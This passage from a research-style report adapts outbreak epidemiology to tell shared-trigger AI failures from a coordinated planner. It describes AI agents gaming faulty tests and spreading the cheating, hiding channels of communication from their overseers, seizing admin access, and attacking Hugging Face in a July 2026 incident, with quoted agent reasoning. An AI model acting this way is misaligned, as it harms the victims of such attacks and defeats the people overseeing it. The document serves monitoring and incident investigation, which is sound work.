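Even so, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. SB 53's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so if it had applied, the report would have been due 69 days after the event. With a 24-hour limit, it would have been due after 55 days. Only faster detection, by OpenAI or by the agency whose server the agent had entered, could have made a larger difference.

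### Whether the reports would reveal a cluster

At present they probably wouldn't reveal one in time to help. Suppose the five vendors in the earlier calculation had to report each complaint within 15 days, and their reports about the bad day arrived evenly over that period. The ten extra complaints would add less than one report a day to the normal five. An analyst counting reports as they arrived would see nothing odd. Someone who sorted the reports by event date could find the cluster, but only about two weeks late.

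Sorting by date requires accurate dates, and sources disagree even about the Medicare breach. The *Services Australia* page in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives 18 June, while the documents from parliament give 19 June, presumably because of time zones. The difference hardly matters for one break-in, but an investigator trying to work out which of three vendors' systems failed first would need exact times on a common clock.

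Reports can also make incidents look clustered in time when they weren't. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and a search on that scale can turn up months of old incidents at once. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes one such batch. A plot of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden outbreak when the company had just searched harder. Reports should therefore give separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure.

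California's law requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Someone looking for a shared trigger would also need to know the exact model version, the data and software the system was using, the company that hosted it, and what it did in what order. Many of these facts are already in logs, so filling in a standard form would take vendors little extra work.

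Another obstacle is that the reports go to different offices. California's emergency office is allowed but not required to pass its reports to the federal government. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it could remove the vendor names and dates that would reveal a cluster of incidents.

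A workable system could have two stages. Within hours of a fault, the vendor would send a short notice giving the time, model version and type of fault, even if it didn't yet know the cause. The full report could follow under the existing deadlines. To catch clusters of small faults, the first stage would need a much lower threshold than SB 53's, and most notices would turn out to be trivial. Vendors would accept this more readily if sending a notice did not count as admitting fault.

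### The antitrust objection

Vendors could also send these notices directly to one another, but they are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private parties who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. A conversation about a dangerous model could easily turn to when each company will release its next model or how good that model is, so a company's lawyers may reasonably prefer to avoid such conversations.

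The main reply to the antitrust concern is that investigators need facts about failures, not prices or release plans. US regulators have accepted a similar argument for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and that such information is usually technical and very different from information about prices. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats.

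These replies work well for incident reports. They work less well for test results, which can reveal what an unreleased model can do, and worst for joint decisions. Five vendors are exchanging facts when they tell each other that their agents are misreading a sanctions list, but they are restricting supply if they agree to withdraw those agents from the market together, even for an excellent reason.

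A neutral office could remove most of the remaining risk. Each vendor would report to the office, which would tell the others only what they needed to know, such as "two other vendors have seen this fault since 9:00". Each vendor would decide for itself how to respond. With so few large vendors, the others might guess who had reported, but they would learn little of commercial value.

Antitrust law also doesn't stop a vendor from warning a victim or a government, so it can't explain why Services Australia had to wait 29 days for a warning after OpenAI recorded the breach.

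### Which monitoring serves which scenario

The table below compares the main ways of collecting evidence. "Simultaneous failure" here means one caused by a shared trigger.

| Measure | Simultaneous failure | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a vendor's transcripts for hidden aims | Little use | Useful |
| Matching cloud bills and credentials to approved work | Little use | Useful |
| Testing different vendors' systems for joint failures | Useful | Helps only by improving the prior odds |
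| Listing the data feeds, software and hosts that systems share | Useful | Little use |
| Pooling incident reports across vendors | Useful | Useful only if the planner acts through several vendors' systems |
| Logging each agent's inputs and actions with exact times and model versions | Useful | Useful |
| Keeping staffed emergency contacts at vendors, users and agencies | Useful | Useful |

A government with little money should start with the last two rows, because they help whichever explanation is right. Investigators could use detailed logs to check whether the agents that failed all received the same input, and whether one system had been in contact with the others beforehand. Someone outside the vendor should hold a copy, since in the invented scenario the vendor's engineers could not log in to their own console. The emergency contacts cost even less. If Services Australia had given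 OpenAI a telephone number that somebody answered at night, the warning would at least not have sat in an inbox for 35 hours.

Who should collect the evidence depends partly on who is paying. Vendors are best placed to search their own transcripts, and they have some reason to do it, because a misbehaving model would damage their business. But no single vendor has much reason to pay for pooled reports or a list of shared dependencies, since most of the benefit goes to others. Without public money or a legal duty, these are the measures most likely to be missing when several vendors' systems fail at the same time.

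## At onset: testing for a shared trigger, spread or a common plan

When systems from several vendors start to misbehave within the same hour, analysts with access to pooled logs can look beyond prior odds. They can check whether the failures are part of the same event, whether the failed systems were all exposed to the same suspected trigger, how the failures spread over time, and whether the damage serves a purpose. Epidemiologists routinely make the first three checks. The fourth takes longer and is more open to dispute.

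### Is there a cluster?

Suppose six vendors each have a 2% chance of an anomaly in any given hour, such as a burst of refused payments. If the anomalies are independent, the probability that five or more vendors have one in the same hour is

P(5 or more) = 6 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98 + 0.02⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

That is about once in 6,000 years, so an analyst who sees it can stop treating the failures as separate pieces of bad luck.

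But the connection between them could still be mundane. The 2% is an average, and some hours are worse than others. Suppose every vendor's chance of an anomaly rises to 20% in one hour out of a hundred, perhaps on a public holiday or just after a popular software update, and is slightly below 2% the rest of the time, so that the average stays the same. Five or more vendors would then have anomalies in the same hour about once every seven years. A shared trigger, a planner, contagion, joint defection and an outside cause would also make failures coincide, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

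Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, advise courts on a similar problem. When many patients die on one nurse's shifts, investigators have to decide whether anyone committed a crime and, if so, who. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland accused the nurse Jane Bolding of murdering patients. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figure showed that she was present but didn't connect her to any criminal act.

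The epidemiologist's figure is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work. People easily mistake it for the probability that only chance was at work. Green and colleagues point out that medical serial killers are so rare that coincidence might still be the more likely explanation for a cluster that is a million times more probable under murder than under coincidence. The same applies to a common plan if investigators start by giving it very low odds.

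Analysts can also make a cluster look rarer than it is by multiplying p-values from different vendors. At the trial of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, a criminologist multiplied the p-values from three hospitals and got one in 342 million. Such a product shrinks with each hospital added, even if nothing odd happened at any of them. Six vendors with a p-value of 0.5 each would give a product of about 0.016, while the correct combined p-value is about 0.76. Later calculations put the probability in de Berk's case as high as one in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

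The once-in-6,000-years figure is also weak because it applies to only one group of six vendors, chosen in advance. A monitoring office would watch many combinations of industries, regions and types of fault. If it watched 1,000 separate groups, it should expect a false alarm of this size about every six years. *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* (2009) describes the same difficulty in public health, where any of thousands of schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods could have reported a cluster of cancers.

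Before counting anything, analysts need a *case definition*, a rule for deciding which systems have failed. *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreak investigation from the US public-health agency CDC, warns investigators to keep the suspected cause out of this definition. In the invented hour, a case could be "any agent that refused its owner's instruction after 8:00", but "any agent that refused a payment after reading the sanctions list" would guarantee that every case had read the list. Similarly, once de Berk was under suspicion, hospital officials identified eight more deaths or resuscitations from her shifts as suspicious.

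Reports can also rise without a rise in failures. For disease reports, CDC lists new procedures, greater public interest and laboratory errors among the usual reasons. With AI, the monitors may be at fault. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three monitoring agents from one model family that all mistake a brief network delay for broken hardware and start an unnecessary switch to backup machines. Because the agents share a model family, their three alarms amount to one observation, so someone should check a few of the reported failures by hand.

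### Does failure follow exposure?

Green and colleagues describe a rise in deaths on a neonatal ward in England that raised suspicions of foul play. A statistician worked out when the deaths had started to rise, and a neonatologist recognised the date as that of a change in milk formula supplier. The cluster had drawn attention to the staff, but it was more useful to ask what had changed for the babies.

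Investigators can make the same comparison between AI systems that met a suspected trigger and those that did not. Suppose 50 agents received the corrupted sanctions list overnight and 40 of them failed, while only 2 of 50 similar agents without the list did. The failure rates are 80% and 4%, so the *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, is 20. That is a very strong association by the standards of outbreak investigations. CDC describes an outbreak caused by beef served at a company banquet. Of the 81 guests who ate the beef, 53 became ill, compared with 4 of the 35 who did not eat it, which gives a risk ratio of 5.7.

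The exceptions are worth investigating because the two agents that failed without the list may have received its contents from another agent, and the ten that received the list and kept working may have a setting that other companies could copy.

Often nobody will have a full list of the agents at risk, but investigators can still compare the systems known to have failed with a sample of healthy ones. During a 1990 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in a Louisiana town, investigators found that 25 of 27 patients had shopped at one grocery store, compared with 28 of 54 healthy residents. The odds of having shopped there were 11.6 times as high among the patients. The investigators then asked where people had gone inside the store and narrowed the source to a machine that sprayed mist on the vegetables. A laboratory found the bacterium in the machine's water. An AI investigation might similarly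 trace failures to a data supplier, and then to a single line in one of its files.

Exposure can mislead when the exposed agents also share something else. Suppose 48 of the 50 agents that received the list run on one vendor's model, as do 2 of the 50 that did not. Forty of those 48 agents fail, as do both of those 2, and no agent on any other model fails. The totals are still 40 of 50 and 2 of 50, but now every agent that failed runs on the same model, and the list may have nothing to do with the failures. Analysts should therefore compare agents that run on the same model and differ in whether they received the list.

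Investigators can also deliberately expose a healthy subject to the suspected cause, which epidemiologists can't do with a suspected poison. If a clean copy of the agent, in a closed environment, refuses the same payments when it gets the list and makes them when it doesn't, the list is almost certainly part of the cause. If the fault doesn't recur, the result is harder to interpret. The test may lack some other condition that was present that morning, or the copy may be misaligned and recognise that it is being tested.

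Even a reproducible trigger doesn't rule out intent, because someone may have planted it. Analysts should check whether the trigger's contents explain what the agents did. A false entry in a sanctions list explains why an agent refused to pay the company it names, but not why an agent locked engineers out of a console. Analysts should also trace the trigger to its origin. When people in The Dalles, Oregon, caught salmonella, investigators traced the illness to salad bars in several restaurants but could find no ingredient or distributor that the restaurants shared. A year later, a member of a local cult admitted that the cult had contaminated the salad bars. The CDC advises considering a deliberate act when an outbreak doesn't fit the usual patterns of transmission.

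A public event is harder to test as a shared trigger than a corrupted file, because almost every system will have encountered it. If a war breaks out at 8:00 and agents everywhere read the news, there is no unexposed group to compare them with. An AI planning a treacherous turn could also choose that morning as cover. *What failure looks like* suggests that misaligned systems could turn against people in the same crisis that causes brittle ones to fail.

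Analysts could separate these cases by replaying parts of the event separately, as in the earlier test that combined overstretched staff with correct inputs. If an agent fails on the crisis's strange data even when the news is calm and its supervisors are present, it is probably brittle.

### What shape is the curve?

Epidemiologists plot the number of new cases against time. If everyone ate the same bad meal, cases rise steeply to a peak and then fall more gradually, all within one *incubation period*, the time from exposure to first symptoms. If the source keeps making people sick, the curve reaches a plateau. If the disease spreads from person to person, each generation of cases infects the next, and in theory the curve shows a series of increasingly tall peaks, one incubation period apart.

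The table below shows two invented outbreaks of 93 failures each among AI agents. In the contagious one, each failed agent causes two more to fail in the next ten minutes.

| New failures | 0–10 min | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | 30–40 min | 40–50 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trigger | 60 | 25 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Contagion | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

The best evidence that bad behaviour among AI agents can produce a rising curve comes from Vaid, who ran 17 experiments on cheating with models from several vendors. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

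For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round, and another 64 that always submitted honest code. The other agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, were free to cheat or not. On the first problem, 11% of them cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

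The 44% and 2% are an exposure comparison like the one for the sanctions list, except that the exposure here is a cheating neighbour. The risk ratio is 22, almost the same as in the invented example, so a high ratio alone can't distinguish contagion from a shared trigger. Distinguishing them also requires knowing what the exposure was and whether each case came after contact with an earlier one.

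Even in these networks, some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate experiment to find out why, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none that saw an empty record. Every agent in the network faced the same impossible test, so a shared trigger was contributing to the spread. The spread also depended heavily on the task, since none of 3,055 submissions on a second problem was a cheat.

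Some of Vaid's smaller experiments give better evidence that the exposure caused the cheating, because they changed only what the agents saw. In one, Vaid added a single cheat, which an automatic check had accepted, to the record of teammates' work. Cheating rose from 44% to 96% among copies of GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% among copies of GPT-4.1. Rejecting cheats did not stop the copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the shared record went on to cheat. So if failures keep spreading after responders have caught the first offender, that alone is poor evidence that somebody is directing them.

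Restarting agents may be more informative. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. This kind of contagion seems to depend mostly on what an agent has recently read. If an agent goes wrong again after a restart, with no access to the old messages or notes, it has probably met a trigger that is still active or has a problem in its weights.

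Contagion can also cross from one vendor's models to another's, though very unevenly. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they tampered with their tests, then showed other models five samples of the resulting code. Tampering appeared in about 74% of the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote afterward and 73% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but in only 0.2% of GPT-5.5's. Vaid found a different ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested was more likely to cheat after seeing one. If two vendors' agents fail and a third's do not, the failures may have spread only to the susceptible models, so analysts needn't suppose that anyone chose the targets.

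Whether a bad habit grows or dies out depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case produces. Hu and colleagues analyse this for agents that each look at *k* earlier programs that passed the tests. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *u* the probability that it passes by honest work. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of passing programs by about

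R = kθ / u

With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 when honest work succeeds 80% of the time, so the cheating fades. If honest work succeeds only 30% of the time, R rises to about 1.7 and the cheating grows. This fits Hu and colleagues' observation that tampering mostly faded along chains of agents on the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains on hard ones. A habit that agents had passed around harmlessly for months could therefore start spreading rapidly on the day a crisis made their normal work impossible. The crisis would look like a shared trigger, but it would be only part of the cause, because agents were already passing the habit around.

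Plotting cases in intervals that are too long can hide these patterns. In a CDC example, the same salmonella outbreak has three peaks when plotted in six-hour intervals but only one in 24-hour intervals. Agents can read and act on a message in seconds, so a contagion that passes through ten generations in five minutes would appear as a single tall bar on a chart with ten-minute intervals. A shared trigger can also look like spread. If agents received a bad file overnight but act on it only when they next make a payment, the curve will follow the payment timetable and may show several waves. Analysts can reduce this problem by measuring time from when each agent received the file.

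CDC teaches its trainees that real outbreaks rarely match the textbook shapes. A planner can produce almost any curve, and several systems that defect after the same news would produce one close to the curve of an outbreak from one contaminated meal. The shape is therefore a useful clue for separating a shared trigger from contagion, but it is very weak evidence about intent.

Tracing each failure to an earlier one may not show that the failure spread, because connected systems also tend to be alike. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that without strong assumptions, observation generally can't distinguish people influencing their friends from people befriending those who resemble them. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with social ties often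 share an environment. Similarly, banks that consult the same fraud database may well buy the same sanctions list. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem for OpenAI agents that found exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the behavior spread.

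Analysts can make some progress by sorting systems by both exposures at once. The table below sorts the 100 agents in the invented example this way. "Contact" means that an agent exchanged data with a failed agent before its own failure, if it had one.

| | Contact with a failed agent | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Received the list | 28 of 35 failed | 12 of 15 failed |
| Did not receive it | 1 of 15 failed | 1 of 35 failed |

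The list accounted for nearly all the failures. Among agents that received it, the failure rate was 80% with or without contact. Analysts who looked only at contact might conclude that the fault was contagious, because 29 of 50 agents with contact had failed, compared with 13 of 50 without.

### Do the actions add up to one plan?

The doctor Harold Shipman first came under suspicion because so many of his patients had died. The police investigated in 1998 but found too little evidence to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and then found that he had given lethal doses of sedatives and falsified medical records. An English court convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Green and colleagues use the case to show how further evidence can greatly change the odds when a cluster alone leaves them uncertain. In an AI emergency, the closest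 equivalent to the wills is a record of who gained money, computers or access.

A concentration index can show whether the gains went to many accounts or a few. If *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the accounts' shares of the total, then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the probability that two pounds, picked at random from the missing money, went to the same account. If 100 accounts received 1% each, H is 0.01. If one account received 70% and thirty others received 1% each, H is about 0.49. Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of recipients, which is 100 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

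A low index is reassuring only if the accounts have different owners. If a planner spread money evenly over 100 accounts, the index would be 0.01, but it would rise to 1 once investigators discovered that the planner controlled them all. A high index can also have an innocent cause, because payment agents that cannot complete a transfer may all be designed to put the money in the same holding account. Analysts should compare the index with an ordinary morning's and check whether anyone has since moved or spent the money.

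Analysts can then look for division of labour, in which one group's actions help another's at the right moment. Suppose agents locked engineers out of control consoles 12 times, and 9 of the lockouts came in the five minutes before somebody tried to stop agents at a different firm. Analysts can shift each firm's log by a random amount of time, count the matches again, and repeat this 10,000 times. If they usually find two matches and never as many as nine, the timing was probably not a coincidence.

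The result may still come from a shared timetable. If every firm holds an emergency call at 9:30 and makes changes straight afterwards, random shifts will destroy that pattern too, so it will look like coordination. Shared feedback has a similar effect. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Their guesses became strongly linked over time, though there was little real coordination between them. When Riedl gave each agent a different persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents began to complement one another. Separate systems can therefore divide some labour without exchanging messages, although in this case the instructions encouraged it.

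Simple errors can also invalidate coordination tests, as one did in Murtuza's *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to research tasks. Murtuza took pairs of edits made to the same page within a set time, counted how many pairs came from two different agents, and compared that count with the counts after shuffling the agents' names. In the first analysis, the program had already discarded every pair from a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were bound to come from different agents. The resulting p-value of about 0.0005 looked like strong evidence of coordination, but the error made it meaningless.

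After Murtuza corrected this, the result reversed. In 88.6% of the pairs, the two edits came from different agents, significantly less than chance would predict, because agents often made several edits in a row to the same page. Yet the agents were coordinating. Nearly a third of all edits contained language used to relay answers, and investigators had published many of the messages. An analyst who relied on the corrected statistic could have missed this coordination, even though it was visible in the messages. When analysts have the messages, they should read them first and use timing tests mainly where messages are missing.

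Finding no messages between systems doesn't show that they acted separately by accident. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion as requiring direct or indirect communication, which includes watching what other agents have done. But systems might defect together without communicating in either way.

A common purpose does not always mean that one system is in charge. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a coding project and instructed one to spread a belief. In one run, the belief was that AI should dominate humans. Other agents in that run abandoned the project, probed the cloud service they were running on, and recorded in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network". This would look very much like a plot to someone who arrived late, and they would need the message history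 to tell whether the first agent was still directing the others or had only started them off. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and three of the six models tested did not adopt the belief about AI dominance.

The choice of targets may also point to a plan. Analysts could rank every system within the agents' reach by how much control it gives, then check whether the damage falls mainly on those at the top. A shared trigger could easily produce the same pattern, because important systems have more agents connected to them and people notice their failures sooner, so analysts need to allow for both effects.

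When systems from different vendors all go for the same target, they may not have communicated. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often match each other's choices without communicating, by settling on whichever option stands out. The models often did as well as people, and those from the same family agreed more. Suppose six systems could each attack any of 50 consoles. If they choose at random, the probability that they all pick the same one is about 3 in a billion. If one console is so obviously important that each would pick it 60% of the time, the probability that all six pick it is nearly 5%. Agreement on an obscure target would be much better evidence of contact than agreement on an obvious one.

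Agents' reactions to countermeasures may be the most informative sign, because responders can create this evidence themselves. A blocked agent trying another route is only weak evidence of a common plan, since ordinary agents do this to finish a task. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had first failed to get the data elsewhere. The evidence is stronger if blocking one agent changes the behaviour of another whose work the block didn't affect. If a bank quietly cuts off its payment agents and a haulage firm's agents immediately start copying their credentials, something has probably connected the two groups. Responders would first have to rule out shared data, because logistics agents that read payment records would react to missing payments even without a common plan.

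Averages can hide this kind of reaction when only a few agents show it. On the German wiki, a volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting the agents' pages. Murtuza found that edits to a page fell by an average of 0.6 in the week after a deletion, which suggests that the agents gave up. We would expect part of this fall anyway if the moderator tended to delete pages soon after a burst of activity. But agents using 53 different names re-created pages the moderator had deleted. Someone looking for a determined minority should follow individual agents and the pages they restored.

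The results of these tests can conflict, particularly if a planner has used a real or staged trigger as cover. If a planner would arrange a convincing trigger 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, a perfect result on the exposure test favours an accident by only 10 to 3. If responders also see agents at one firm react to a block at another, and judge this 20 times as likely with a planner as in an accident, the two results together favour a planner by 6 to 1, provided they are independent. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 9 on a planner would now have odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

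## A worked case: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is a good case for trying out ways to tell the two scenarios apart, because investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning, which people in a real catastrophe might not have. But it doesn't meet the definition of either scenario. All the agents belonged to one company, so it wasn't a simultaneous failure, and nobody has found a plan that existed before OpenAI's test began.

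Two reports from 26 August contain most of the evidence. The first is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined OpenAI's records from the inside. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

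### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and they found they could leave notes for each other there.

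Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
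|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others found it and added their own | An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet use |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the shared service | An alert led responders to a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use caused an outage | OpenAI investigated, found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
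| 8–10 July | They started new message boards and found Hugging Face login details online | OpenAI did not detect the new activity |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Some still had access to OpenAI's shared service | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
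| 19–21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert, linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day |

The outage on 4 July gave OpenAI a chance to prevent the attack. After finding that agents had taken over the shared service, its responders repaired the weakness and reported it to the software's developer, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary security fault. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. But responders had come across the message board a week earlier, so the company already had evidence in its records that the agents were working together.

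Hugging Face saw the attack only from the receiving end. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described an autonomous system of AI agents that had carried out many thousands of actions, and said that it did not know which model was involved. It supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one, and it informed law enforcement. Either possibility would suggest a human attacker, though NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company suspected an agent acting on its own. It would have been hard to tell from Hugging Face's logs whether a human was behind the attack or an agent was acting on its own.

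The two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day, ten days after the attack began.

### Impossible tasks as a shared trigger

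ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved as instructed, because the specified weakness doesn't give access to the hidden code. They had not intended this. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

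(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This association is even stronger than the one between the corrupted sanctions list and failure in the invented example. But difficult tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the board. The ratio probably reflects both the difficulty of the tasks and the longer work. Comparing agents that had the same reasoning allowance but different tasks would help to separate the two effects.

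Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and divided the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so more than 70% of those 4,400 must have stayed off it.

Rebuilding the shared service on 6 July erased all the old messages, but agents started a new board about a day after testing resumed. They couldn't have picked up the idea from surviving messages, so something else must have made them likely to do it again.

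OpenAI's review of training suggests that the model had learned to communicate without authorisation. The company had trained its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, but some also learned to use improvised channels when that tool was unavailable, and training sometimes rewarded this. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, the rate of more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An impossible task may therefore have triggered a tendency that thousands of copies already shared.

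The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. They could have gotten a perfect score by submitting them, but the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to think that a scorer would check how they obtained each code. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was therefore an attempt to learn about a check that didn't exist. Hundreds of agents acting on one misunderstanding looks more like a common-cause failure, although a planner could make the same mistake.

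### How the attack spread

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. After six hours, the number was only 76. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the growth partly followed OpenAI's launch schedule. An analyst who knew only when each agent had joined might have mistaken the later increases for faster spread from agent to agent.

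About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack itself when one of them showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, though some may have helped only briefly.

This was contagion, but it would have been easy to mistake for a shared trigger. One post on a message board can reach hundreds of agents at once, so a graph of cases over time looks more like one from a contaminated meal than one from a disease that spreads from person to person. Investigators could tell the difference because they could trace individual messages. Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had produced them.

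The 90% figure can't show how much the board itself mattered without a comparison group. The largest set of records that Wijk and colleagues used came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board. This was a sensible way to study the board, but it left out similar agents that never saw it, so these records can't show how often those agents attacked Hugging Face.

The agents' reasoning shows that other agents influenced at least some of them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But agents also had the same ideas separately. Two seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the agent that started the main board did not know that others had already started a smaller one.

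### A coordinator without full control

About ten hours after the main board began, its founder passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger allowance. That agent began organising research into ways of cheating the scorer. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

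These figures show that the agents were organised, but not that one agent controlled them. If no other agent sent more than 10% of the assignments, the concentration index introduced earlier would be at most 0.10, so the assignments would be at least as spread out as if ten agents had sent equal shares.

This coordinator was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of a search that the board's founder had started, and other agents took the lead as it developed. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack then weakened, but so many ordinary participants had also stopped that we can't tell how much it had depended on its leaders.

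The agents also divided the work. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing the test, so that others could use what they learned. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little time left and pressed reluctant ones to volunteer. One agent hesitated to give up its large remaining allowance, but decided "Sacrifice rational."

The coordination often went wrong. One agent announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite an instruction to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. This looks much more like many agents inventing rules as they went along than one agent carrying out a plan prepared in advance, although a single planner might also have trouble managing its copies.

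Investigators should therefore treat division of labour as weaker evidence of a planner than it might have seemed before July 2026. Suppose they had expected to see it in 50% of cases with a planner and 2% of cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 25. If they now expect it in 20% of cases without a planner, the ratio falls to 2.5. This correction matters most when the agents can exchange messages and run on a model trained to collaborate, and less for systems from different vendors with no known channel between them.

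### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. Agents often had several reasons. The classification found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

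The two August reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer. Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI’s rogue-agent incident* attributes the newer explanation, that they wanted to understand the scorer, to both reports, but OpenAI's report keeps the original one. The disagreement matters for how developers design tests, but less for deciding whether there was a planner, because both motives concern passing the test.

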